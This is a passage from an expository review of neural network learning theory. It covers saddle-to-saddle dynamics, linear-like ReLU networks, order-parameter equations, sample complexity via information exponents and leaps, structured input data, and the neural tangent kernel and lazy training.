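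The evidence is weaker for ReLU networks. The results on saddles and proportional neurons apply to them, but the analysis of training covers only linear and quadratic networks with one hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues show one ReLU network in which the input weights line up along one ray during the plateau and along two rays at the end. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) reports that deeper ReLU networks have a bias towards low rank as they escape the first saddle.

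Not every activation function allows stepwise learning. Tanh is nearly linear around zero, so early in training a tanh network with small weights aligns with the strongest mode, as a linear network does. But proportional neurons don't stay proportional once their inputs leave that nearly linear range, and Zhang and colleagues expect that such networks generally don't move from saddle to saddle.

A smooth exponential fall in the loss is also an unreliable sign of lazy training, though researchers often treat it as one. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights of exactly the rank the task required, the loss fell exponentially, yet the network reached the low-rank solution typical of rich training.

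### ReLU networks that behave like linear ones

Some ReLU networks follow the linear equations much more closely. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, proved that the only odd functions that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases can express are linear. (A function is odd if changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output.) Since max(0, z) = ½(z + |z|), the network computes

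f(x) = ½ Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢ·x + ½ Σᵢ vᵢ |wᵢ·x|.

The first sum is linear. The second keeps its value when x changes sign, so it must be zero if the network computes an odd function. XOR gives the same label to x and −x, which is why this kind of network can represent it.

They also showed that such a network trains like a linear one if the data meet certain symmetry conditions. For example, suppose that for every example x with label y, the dataset also contains −x with label −y, and that the hidden neurons come in opposite pairs, (w, v) and (−w, −v). The output of each pair is v max(0, w·x) − v max(0, −w·x) = v w·x, which is linear. The error r(x) is then odd, so x and −x contribute the same amount, r(x)x, to the gradient, and each neuron is on for exactly one of the two. Each neuron therefore receives half of the average of r(x)x over all the data, wherever the boundary of its gate lies. The pairs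 stay opposite, and the network trains like a linear one at half the speed.

The result of training depends on the initialization as well as the data. In the two-neuron problem of Tinaz and colleagues, the inputs are symmetric and the target is linear, but the network can get stuck at a nonlinear solution if both neurons start on the same side.

An earlier workshop version, *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, used the equivalence to write down complete training curves for certain ReLU networks. It described this as the first such result for nonlinear networks outside the lazy regime. The equivalence also means that some published findings about bias-free ReLU networks are really findings about linear networks. Zhang and colleagues suggested adding biases or using asymmetric data to study nonlinear behaviour.

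Adding biases may have the opposite effect. In experiments in the rich regime, *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* found that biases brought the learning dynamics of ReLU networks closer to those of linear models. The two results are compatible because biases let a network represent more functions, but training doesn't have to use them. A large enough positive bias also keeps a neuron on for every training example, so the neuron is linear on that data.

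### Replacing the neurons with a polynomial

Turnbull and colleagues compromised by keeping a nonlinearity but moving it out of the individual neurons. Their model first multiplies the input by a trainable square matrix A. It then forms all the products of the resulting coordinates (constants, single coordinates, pairs, triples and so on) and adds them up with trainable coefficients, so it can represent any polynomial. Like a neural network, it has two trainable linear maps with a fixed nonlinear operation between them, but the operation acts on the whole hidden vector at once.

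The inputs are Gaussian, with a different variance for each coordinate. If the target has only a few terms and no coordinate has a large share of the variance, training reduces to gradient flow on

loss = ½ Σ_T (y_T − c_T b_T Πᵢ mᵢ^nᵢ)².

The sum runs over the terms T of the target, and y_T is the size of term T. The trainable numbers are b_T, the term's output coefficient, and mᵢ, a multiplier that the first layer applies to coordinate i. The exponent nᵢ is the power of coordinate i in the term. The constant c_T depends on the activation function and the input variances, and is smaller when the term's coordinates vary less. Turnbull and colleagues call these equations the feature ODE (ordinary differential equation).

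For a target with a single linear term, this recovers the equations for p and q, with s = 1/c and τ = 1/c². The learning time is then about (1/c) ln(2/(√c m₀)), where m₀ is the starting value of the multiplier, so halving m₀ adds only 0.69/c.

Quadratic targets behave differently. The feature ODE has its own conservation law: mᵢ² − nᵢb² stays constant. Since b starts at zero, early training on the square of one coordinate follows

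db/dt ≈ c(2b² + m₀²),

and training on the product of two coordinates follows

db/dt ≈ c(b² + m₀²).

The learning time is about π/(2√2 c m₀) for the square and π/(2c m₀) for the product, so the model predicts that the product takes √2 times as long to learn. Halving m₀ doubles both times, but only adds a constant to the learning time of a linear feature, so small initial weights delay quadratic features far more than linear ones.

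When a target has several terms, learning one can speed up learning another. Turnbull and colleagues tested "staircase" targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each z is a coordinate scaled to unit variance. Once the model has learned z₁, the multiplier m₁ is large, and the equations for z₁z₂ become those for a linear term in z₂. The model predicts one drop in the loss for each term. Real networks roughly followed this pattern, with drops at about the predicted times.

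The networks in the main comparison used a shifted version of SiLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, so the agreement may not carry over to ReLU networks. The feature ODE also doesn't follow from a network's training equations by controlled approximations, and Turnbull and colleagues call the match surprising.

The feature ODE can predict the loss well without capturing how individual neurons behave. In a network trained on z₁ + z₁z₂, the neurons ended up with clearly different preactivation variances, which is a sign of specialisation. The ODE cannot describe specialisation because it does not model individual neurons, but it still predicted the loss accurately, so a correct loss curve is weak evidence that a theory has the right features.

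### How far linear predictions reach

Theorists have used linear networks to make predictions about features themselves. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) considered inputs with two properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). In the hidden layer, one direction leads from red circles to red squares and another from blue circles to blue squares. The paper's abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. A score of 1 means the network represents shape in the same way whatever the colour, so a classifier trained to recognise shape on red objects should also work on blue ones.

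What lowers the score is an interaction component, which depends on shape and colour jointly, as XOR does. Let νₓ be the strength of this component relative to shape in the inputs, and νᵧ the same ratio in the targets. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that the score ends at

(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

With νₓ = 1 and νᵧ = ¼, the result is 1/3. If the targets contain no interaction, the final score is 1 regardless of the inputs.

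If νₓνᵧ is below 1, the shape component grows faster than the interaction, so the score can rise above its final value before the interaction catches up. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the score gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. Someone who stopped training during this period would see almost perfect abstraction and might think it was permanent. The proof assumes a symmetric dataset and output weights that are always optimal for the current features.

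Yang and colleagues then put activation functions back, in infinitely wide networks. With erf, an S-shaped function, the final scores stay close to the linear formula when the function's slope is small and regularisation is weak. With ReLU, they can be far from it. Suppose the targets contain no interaction and shape and colour are equally strong. The linear formula gives a score of 1 for all inputs, but with ReLU the preactivations reach that score only if νₓ is at most 1. For νₓ = 3, solving the paper's equation gives about 0.12, and as νₓ grows further the score approaches −1, so the linear theory gets even the sign wrong.

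Its qualitative predictions held up better in practice. Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of coloured shapes. As predicted, the highest score during training was lower in networks with larger initial weights, and the final score was higher in deeper networks and in later layers.

They also proved that, in their infinitely wide model, applying erf or ReLU never increases the absolute value of the score. This led them to remove the activation function from a single block of Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, and train linear classifiers on the model's internal activations for 18 bilingual concepts. Performance on new cases improved or stayed the same for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

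Linear networks also allow an exact account of the start of feature learning. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) computed what a single gradient step does to every layer of a very wide network. Before the step, each layer preserves the similarities between inputs. The step adds one target-aligned component to the similarities in each layer. The component's strength grows with depth, in the ratio 1 : 5 : 14 : 30 for layers one to four. Earlier work by others had found a similar component in the first-layer weights of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, so the effect doesn't depend on linearity, but the linear model makes it possible to follow the effect through many layers.

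The new component does not always improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin applied ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates to limit the effect of noise, to the updated features. The gradient step multiplied all predictions by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage but also amplifies noise. This can improve predictions when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others and the target depends on that direction. They proved that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and shrinkage can beat well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs.

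## Why assume inputs without structure, and what does structure change?

Training a linear network depends on the data only through averages of products of two input or target values. With ReLUs, training can depend on the whole distribution of the inputs, because each ReLU splits them along its own boundary. Theorists often avoid this by assuming isotropic Gaussian inputs, meaning that the d coordinates of x are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. All input directions are then statistically alike, and only the target distinguishes them.

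### From 3,000 weights to 12 numbers

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. Preactivations are weighted sums of the inputs, so all the neurons' preactivations are jointly Gaussian for any weights. Variances and covariances describe such a distribution completely, and the covariance of wᵢ·x and wⱼ·x is wᵢ·wⱼ, the overlap between the two weight vectors.

Take a teacher with input weights w*ₙ and a student with input weights wᵢ. There are three kinds of overlap:

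- Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ, between student neurons;
- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·w*ₙ, between a student neuron and a teacher neuron;
- Tₙₘ = w*ₙ·w*ₘ, between teacher neurons.

The student's error on an input depends on x only through the preactivations of the two networks. The average loss is therefore a function of Q, R, T and the output weights. For ReLU neurons, it is a sum of terms of the form

average of ReLU(a·x) ReLU(b·x) = |a| |b| [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π,

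where θ is the angle between the weight vectors a and b.

The same simplification works for training. Taking the dot product of the gradient-flow equation for wᵢ with w*ₙ, and using the product rule for Q, gives (with r for the error and gᵢ for the gate, as before)

dRᵢₙ/dt = average of r(x) vᵢ gᵢ(x) (w*ₙ·x),

dQᵢⱼ/dt = average of r(x) [vᵢ gᵢ(x) (wⱼ·x) + vⱼ gⱼ(x) (wᵢ·x)].

Everything inside these averages is again a function of the preactivations, so the right-hand sides depend only on the overlaps and the output weights. The equations are therefore closed, with no unknowns beyond the ones they describe.

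Suppose the student has three neurons, the teacher has two, and the inputs have 1,000 dimensions. The student has 3,000 input weights. Q is symmetric, so it has six distinct entries, and R has another six. These 12 order parameters replace the 3,000 weights, and there would still be 12 if the inputs had a million dimensions. (T has three distinct entries, but they never change. Training the output weights adds three more variables.)

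David Saad and Sara Solla derived equations of this kind in 1995 for one-pass training, in which every step uses a fresh example. Since the weights are independent of the new example, its preactivations are Gaussian. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that the order parameters in a real training run stay close to the solution of the equations, with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. The proof requires a fixed number of neurons and a bounded, smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which they studied by experiment.

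The order parameters also show how neurons specialise. When Goldt and colleagues trained only the first layer of networks with an S-shaped activation, the loss stayed on a long plateau while every student neuron overlapped about equally with every teacher neuron. It fell sharply once each student neuron had specialised in one teacher neuron. In ReLU students with more neurons than their teacher, every student neuron instead ended up with some overlap with the teacher's neurons. A sum of ReLUs is easy to rewrite as a different sum of ReLUs, so student and teacher neurons need not match one to one.

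### How many examples it takes to find one direction

Order-parameter equations need starting values, and in high dimensions a random start is nearly uninformative. A random vector of length 1 has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given direction, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. How long training takes to move away from zero overlap depends on the target.

The simplest targets for studying this are single-index models, y = σ(θ·x), where θ is an unknown unit vector and σ is a function of one variable. A multi-index model depends on several directions. XOR on two of d coordinates and the output of a two-neuron teacher each depend on two directions.

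Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analysed one-pass training of a single neuron that has σ as its activation and a weight vector w of length 1. The only order parameter is then m = w·θ. To find the loss, they expanded σ in Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. For Gaussian z these polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so each contributes separately:

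loss = 2 Σⱼ uⱼ² (1 − mʲ),

where uⱼ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree j, scaled to have variance 1. While m is small, the lowest power of m dominates. The information exponent k is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, whose coefficient isn't zero, and m at first grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1).

| Information exponent | Example of σ(z) | Examples needed, up to constants and further logarithms | For d = 1,000 |
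|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(z) | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

When k = 1, the overlap grows at a steady rate from the start. When k = 2, it grows exponentially, taking time proportional to log d to get from 1/√d to a fixed size. When k ≥ 3, the force that enlarges the overlap is almost zero while the overlap is small. Each example also pushes w in a partly random direction. Longer runs need smaller steps to keep this noise from swamping the tiny initial overlap, and this raises the number of examples to about d^(k−1).

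Ben Arous and colleagues proved matching lower bounds, up to logarithms, for a wide range of step sizes. They also showed that when k is 2 or more, this initial search uses almost all the data. Once the overlap is appreciable, about d more examples are enough for any k.

A small change to the target can greatly change how many examples are needed to learn it. The function z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, so it has a linear part and its exponent is 1. Subtracting 3z removes the linear part and raises the number of examples needed from about d to about d².

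### Staircases and leaps

The staircase targets that Turnbull and colleagues used come from earlier work on how learning one direction can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared two targets on inputs made of coin flips (each +1 or −1):

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The two targets, a staircase and a single product, depend on the same four unknown coordinates out of d. A kernel method, which works with fixed features, needs on the order of d⁴ examples or features to learn either one. One-pass training of a network with one hidden layer learns the staircase in about d steps but needs about d³ for the product, because the network can find the staircase's coordinates one at a time but has to find all four of the product's coordinates at once.

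They measure this difficulty by the leap, L. It is the largest number of new coordinates that any term of the target introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the product has leap 4. With Gaussian inputs, a coordinate counts once for each degree of its Hermite polynomial, so the leap of a single-index target is its information exponent. They conjectured that one-pass training takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d if L = 1. XOR has leap 2, so the conjecture gives about d steps, which is consistent with Glasgow's theorem.

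Adding a term can therefore make a target much faster to learn. For d = 1,000, learning z₁z₂z₃z₄ takes on the order of a billion steps, whereas learning z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ takes on the order of a thousand, because its leap is only 2.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the resulting plateaus using a network with 300 neurons and 100 input coordinates. The target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, so the leaps after z₁ were 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. Their proof is narrower than the conjecture, covering only certain targets on Gaussian inputs, with smooth activations and layers trained one after the other. It establishes saddle-to-saddle movement only when the leaps grow during training.

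### Reusing the data

The information exponent and the leap describe training that uses each example only once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for many targets, two gradient steps on the same batch of order d examples are enough to find the relevant directions, whatever the leap L. This disproved Abbe and colleagues' expectation that reuse would reduce the number of examples to about d^(L/2) at best.

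The mechanism is easiest to follow for a neuron that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on the same example. After the first step, w is proportional to yx, so the neuron's preactivation on that example is proportional to the label y. The second step includes the slope of the activation function at that preactivation as a factor, so it depends nonlinearly on the label, through terms such as y² and y³.

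Such terms can have a linear correlation with the right direction even when the label does not. For example, let y = z³ − 3z, with z = θ·x. The average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324. If the network effectively trains on y³, the target's information exponent falls from 3 to 1.

Dandi and colleagues trained a single ReLU neuron on this target with 5,000 input dimensions and batches of 15,000 examples. Reusing one batch gave a clear overlap with θ after two steps, whereas fresh batches gave none. ReLU's Hermite expansion has no z³ − 3z component, so a neuron without a bias gets no information about θ from fresh data.

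A finite overlap doesn't guarantee a small error. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved that a network that reuses its batches can learn any polynomial single-index target to small error from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do it with an order of magnitude fewer, because θ contains d unknown numbers. Their algorithm trains the layers separately and gives the neurons specially designed polynomial activations. But in an experiment with an ordinary ReLU network of 1,024 neurons, reusing batches also gave a low error on z³ − 3z with roughly d examples, while one-pass training found no useful overlap even with on the order of d² examples.

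After reuse, the generative exponent limits learning. This is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce, and it is at most 2 for every polynomial. If σ is even, like z², the generative exponent can't be 1, because every function of y is then even in z and has zero average correlation with z.

For even targets, the remaining gap is a factor of log d. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed that using the whole dataset at every step doesn't remove this factor for the function z² when training maximises the correlation between output and label. A few examples with very large labels dominate the gradient. If z² is capped at a maximum value, full-batch training needs only about d examples, while one-pass training still needs d log d.

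*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for targets with several directions. About d examples suffice for most polynomial targets, but the first layer has to stop training after noise no longer hides the weaker directions and before all the neurons line up with the strongest one. The theorem leaves out targets that have a staircase structure even after transformations of the label, and its condition on the activation excludes ReLU.

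Some targets remain hard to learn. *The Generative Leap* (2025) reports that two broad classes of efficient algorithm need about d^(s/2) examples to learn single-index models with generative exponent s above 2. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) presents a gradient-based method for any value of s.

Reusing examples also undoes part of the original simplification. The weights now depend on the examples being reused, so the preactivations on those examples are no longer Gaussian, even though the inputs are. Dandi and colleagues could still describe training exactly, but their equations involve its whole history. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) also emphasises this dependence on history.

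### Too many overlaps

Order parameters also lose their advantage in wide networks. If the student and teacher each have 1,000 neurons and d = 1,000, Q and R have about 1.5 million distinct entries, more than the student's one million input weights.

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, studied one-pass training when width and input dimension grow in proportion. They tracked the distribution of overlaps rather than each overlap individually. Early in training, this distribution is close to Gaussian and two order parameters are enough. The student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, but no student neuron yet resembles a particular teacher neuron.

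The short description fails once specialisation begins. Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of equations for this stage, but they estimated that it starts after a time of order k^r/(log k)^(r−2), where k is the width and r is the lowest degree above 2 in the Hermite expansion of the activation function. ReLU has a degree-4 term but no degree-3 term, so r = 4, and doubling the width delays specialisation by a factor of nearly 16. Even with ideal inputs, the individual features of a wide network are harder to describe than its early loss.

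### What goes wrong when inputs are not Gaussian

Overlaps between weight vectors no longer determine neurons' average outputs when the inputs are coin flips (±1 with equal probability). For example, the weight vectors (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, 1, 0, …)/√2 both have length 1, so with Gaussian inputs their neurons have the same average output, 0.40. With coin flips, the first neuron's average output is 0.50 and the second's is 0.35. The average now depends on the shape of the preactivation's distribution as well as its variance, so higher moments such as the average fourth power also matter.

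If a neuron spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 coin flips, its average output is again about 0.40. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions is nearly Gaussian even if the contributions aren't. Much of the theory of structured data depends on whether something similar holds for the features a network learns.

### Unequal variances

The mildest kind of structure keeps the inputs Gaussian but lets some directions vary more than others. If the inputs have covariance matrix Γ, the preactivations are still jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps wᵢ·Γwⱼ. But the equations for these overlaps contain wᵢ·Γ²wⱼ, the equations for those contain wᵢ·Γ³wⱼ, and so on. A closed system needs as many sets of overlaps as there are distinct variances. Two sets are enough if one direction has its own variance and the rest share another, but if all 1,000 variances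 differ, the reduction may save nothing.

Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, studied single-index targets on inputs with one such high-variance direction, or spike. If the spike is large enough and points along θ, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the information exponent.

A spike in the input variance along θ can help because it makes a random neuron's preactivation more correlated with θ·x before training. With 10,000 dimensions and equal variances, the correlation for a typical random neuron is only 0.01. If the variance along θ is 100 times that in the other directions, the correlation rises to about 0.1, and if it is 10,000 times, to about 0.7. The neuron then starts with much of the overlap that training would otherwise have to produce. A spike in an irrelevant direction does not have this benefit.

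Structure in the inputs doesn't always help training. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found that a common version of gradient descent, which keeps the weight vector on a sphere, can miss the target direction even when the spike points exactly along it. Normalising the weights in a way that resembles batch normalisation, a standard technique in practical networks, can correct this. The new assumption is that the covariance has a simple form and is aligned with the target.

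### Data on a hidden manifold

Real inputs often have far fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates of about 15 degrees of freedom for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

*Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) introduced the hidden manifold model to represent such data. The model generates each input by drawing a list of Gaussian latent variables, mixing them linearly into a longer list, and applying a nonlinear function to every entry. The resulting inputs lie on a curved surface of lower dimension than the input space. The label depends on the latent variables, and therefore on the input's position on the surface.

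These inputs are neither independent nor Gaussian. But a preactivation is a sum over many of their coordinates, each of which depends only weakly on any one latent variable. The paper proved a Gaussian Equivalence Property, which says that the preactivations behave like jointly Gaussian variables in high dimensions. Their covariances are again enough to describe one-pass training of a network with one hidden layer, using a set of integro-differential equations.

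The model makes structured data solvable, but it doesn't make learning easy. Cornacchia and Massoulié note that the analysis lets the number of latent variables grow with the number of inputs, and that the resources needed for learning still depend on the number of inputs. Instead of assuming independent inputs, the analysis assumes that there are many well-mixed latent variables and that no neuron relies too heavily on a few coordinates. In effect, the theorem identifies a kind of structured data on which a network behaves as it would on Gaussian data with the right covariance.

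### Clusters of redundant inputs

Cornacchia and Massoulié considered the opposite case, in which the number of latent variables stays fixed while the number of inputs grows. Each latent variable is a coin flip with its own cluster of inputs, and every input in the cluster is a noisy copy of that flip. The label can be any function of the latent variables. The motivating example is genetics, where a few biological programmes may regulate large groups of genes.

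This structure makes learning much easier because redundant inputs make a random neuron's preactivation depend substantially on the relevant variables before any training. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs in two equal clusters, and each input matches its latent variable 90% of the time. For a neuron with random weights of variance 1/10,000, each latent variable typically shifts the preactivation by about 0.57, against noise of about 0.6. If each latent variable appeared in only one of the 10,000 inputs, it would shift the preactivation by about 0.01.

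They proved that one gradient step on the first layer, followed by training of the second, can learn the target to any fixed accuracy. The number of examples needed grows only with the square of log d, so going from a thousand input coordinates to a million multiplies it by four. For comparison, one-pass training needs about d³ examples to learn the product of four coordinates when the inputs are unstructured.

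The theorem replaces independent inputs with independent latent variables and requires every cluster to carry a strong signal. When the total signal stays fixed as inputs are added, the number of examples in earlier results on similar mixtures is still proportional to d. The computational burden also shifts from the inputs to the N latent variables, since the number of neurons in the theorem is proportional to 2^N and the number of second-layer steps to 4^N. With ten latent variables, these factors are about a thousand and a million.

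The proof uses polynomial activations instead of ReLU. It also bounds the final error without predicting the loss curve, since a fixed number of latent variables offers no high-dimensional limit in which closed equations for order parameters could emerge. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers together in the usual way. (Clusters can also be nested inside larger clusters, as in the Random Hierarchy Model, for which Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that deep networks can learn efficiently.)

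### Images and localised features

Networks sometimes behave the same way on images as on Gaussian inputs. When Goldt and colleagues replaced their Gaussian inputs with MNIST digits but still used the teacher to label them, the student's final error grew with its number of surplus neurons in the same way. But this comparison covered only the error, and a network's features can depend on the images in ways that a Gaussian theory misses.

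A well-known example is the localised receptive field. A neuron in the first hidden layer may start with random weights on every pixel and end up responding only to a small patch of the image. Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt studied this in 2022 with synthetic images whose statistics were the same at every position. Fully connected networks developed localised fields when the images had sharp edges, which make the pixel values strongly non-Gaussian. Networks trained on Gaussian inputs with the same covariances developed fields that stayed spread out.

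If the covariance is the same at every position, its principal directions are waves that extend across the whole image, so a theory based on covariances alone predicts waves rather than localised features. Localised features have to come from higher moments. They also undermine the argument for Gaussian preactivations, since a neuron that responds to a few neighbouring pixels no longer sums many weakly related contributions.

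Higher moments can make learning easier or harder. If only they carry information about the label, random features do badly, and Cornacchia and Massoulié cite work in which neural networks learn such tasks much more efficiently. The search can still be slow, for the same reason it is slow when the information exponent is high. According to Zhou and colleagues, correlations between latent variables lower the effective exponent and speed up learning. For their synthetic images, Ingrosso and Goldt replace independence with another strong assumption, that every position has the same statistics. Real photographs satisfy this only roughly.

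## Why do features stop changing in the simplest infinite-width limit?

A theory that assumes very wide layers can keep the ReLUs and work with almost any data. In the simplest infinite-width limit, training becomes as easy to solve as linear regression, but only because the features stop changing.

### Small moves that add up

Take a one-hidden-layer network with N neurons and multiply its output by 1/√N:

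f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

Suppose the inputs have length 1 and all the weights start as independent standard normal numbers. Each term in the sum is then of order one and has a random sign. The terms largely cancel, so their sum is only of order √N, and the factor 1/√N keeps the initial output at order one for any width.

This factor also enters the training equations:

dvᵢ/dt = (1/√N) × average of r(x) max(0, wᵢ·x),

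dwᵢ/dt = (1/√N) × average of r(x) vᵢ gᵢ(x) x.

Over a fixed training time, each neuron's weights therefore move by about 1/√N. This changes the neuron's term by about 1/√N and the output by about 1/N. Unlike the initial terms, these changes don't cancel, because gradient descent moves every neuron to reduce the same errors. Together, the N neurons change the output by an amount of order one, which is enough to fit the labels.

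So far, this treats the output as a linear function of the weights. The largest corrections come from products of two small moves, such as the change in vᵢ times the change in wᵢ, and from gates that switch. Added up over all the neurons, they change the output by only about 1/√N. Up to constants, the sizes are:

| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of each neuron's weights | 0.1 | 0.01 |
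| Change in the output due to one neuron | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in the output due to all neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Correction to the linear approximation | 0.1 | 0.01 |

As N tends to infinity, the correction vanishes and the network becomes linear in its weights but stays nonlinear in its input, the reverse of a deep linear network.

### A kernel that stays fixed

Combining the two training equations gives the rate at which the output changes for any input x:

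df(x)/dt = average over training examples x′ of Θ(x, x′) r(x′), where

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, wᵢ·x) max(0, wᵢ·x′) + vᵢ² gᵢ(x) gᵢ(x′) x·x′].

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly an error on x′ changes the output for x. The part with the two ReLUs comes from training the output weights, and the part with the two gates comes from training the input weights.

These equations hold at any width, but in a narrow network Θ changes during training. In a very wide one, Θ is an average over so many random neurons that it hardly depends on which ones were drawn, and moves of size 1/√N are too small to change it. For two inputs at an angle φ, Θ tends to [sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ]/2π, which doesn't depend on the labels. This is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.47 at 60 degrees and 0.16 at right angles.

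In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in infinitely wide networks of any depth. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though they expected the result to hold without smoothness. In their experiments with ReLU networks, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps with 500 neurons per hidden layer but barely changed with 10,000.

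With a fixed kernel, the errors on n training examples obey a linear equation,

dr/dt = −(1/n) Θr,

where r is now the list of n errors and Θ the n × n table of kernel values. Certain patterns of error across the examples, the eigenvectors of Θ/n, keep their shape and only shrink. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). There are no plateaus like those of deep linear networks, because every pattern shrinks from the start at its own constant rate.

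For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The errors in the corresponding patterns take about 15, 640 and 890 units of time to halve. The fastest pattern is nearly constant across the digits, so the network corrects its average output about 40 times faster than it learns the next pattern. We can therefore use the kernel to predict the loss curve and the order of learning before training starts.

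### Almost no gates switch

Gate switching, which makes small ReLU networks hard to analyse, becomes negligible in this limit. A typical preactivation is of order one and moves by only about 1/√N. A neuron's gate can therefore switch only if its preactivation started within about 1/√N of zero, which is true of only about 1/√N of the neurons. For a given input, the number of gates that switch can grow like √N, but the share that switch shrinks like 1/√N.

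*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) studies one-hidden-layer networks whose weights stay at their random initial values while only the biases train. Each neuron has a gate for each training example, which is 1 if the neuron is on for that example and 0 if it is off. As long as the gates stay fixed, the output is linear in the biases, and training is a least-squares problem with the gates as its features. Each bias has one threshold per training example. When the bias crosses a threshold, one feature changes between 0 and 1 and a new least-squares problem begins.

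The kernel for this kind of training is proportional to the share of neurons that are on for both inputs, so one neuron switching on or off for an input changes any entry of the kernel by at most a constant times 1/N. Chaudhari and Moura proved that, with high probability, the number of switches per input is at most a constant times √N. The theorem assumes inputs of length 1 and a fixed training time.

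They tested this on 30 training points drawn from a sphere in five dimensions, with the target sin(2x₁) + ½x₂² and 3,000 steps of gradient descent:

| Width | Gates switched per training input | Share of gates | Relative change in kernel | Difference from fixed-gate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 2.1% |
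| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 1.5% |

The last column shows how far the network's predictions on new inputs differ from those of a model whose gates never switch, relative to how much that model's predictions changed in training. More gates switch in the wider networks, but the switches affect the predictions less. However, the problem is very small, and a network that is wide enough for 30 points may not be wide enough for 30,000, because the proof's bound on how far each bias can move grows with the number of examples and the training time.

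### Output scale matters more than width

A model can be lazy without being wide. For example, the model f = α(w² − 1) has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and is trained to output 1. It does so when w = √(1 + 1/α). If α = 1, the weight moves to 1.41, and the slope of f with respect to w rises by 41%. If α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the slope rises by 0.5%, so training is almost linear.

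*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that this works for essentially any smooth model whose initial output is close to zero. If we multiply the output by a large α, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the model stays close to its linear approximation. Larger initial weights have a similar effect in a ReLU network without biases, because they also scale up the output. With one hidden layer, for example, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four.

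Width leads to laziness only in combination with a particular output factor. For a factor c(N), Chizat and colleagues bounded a measure of nonlinearity by a constant times

1/√N + 1/(N c(N)).

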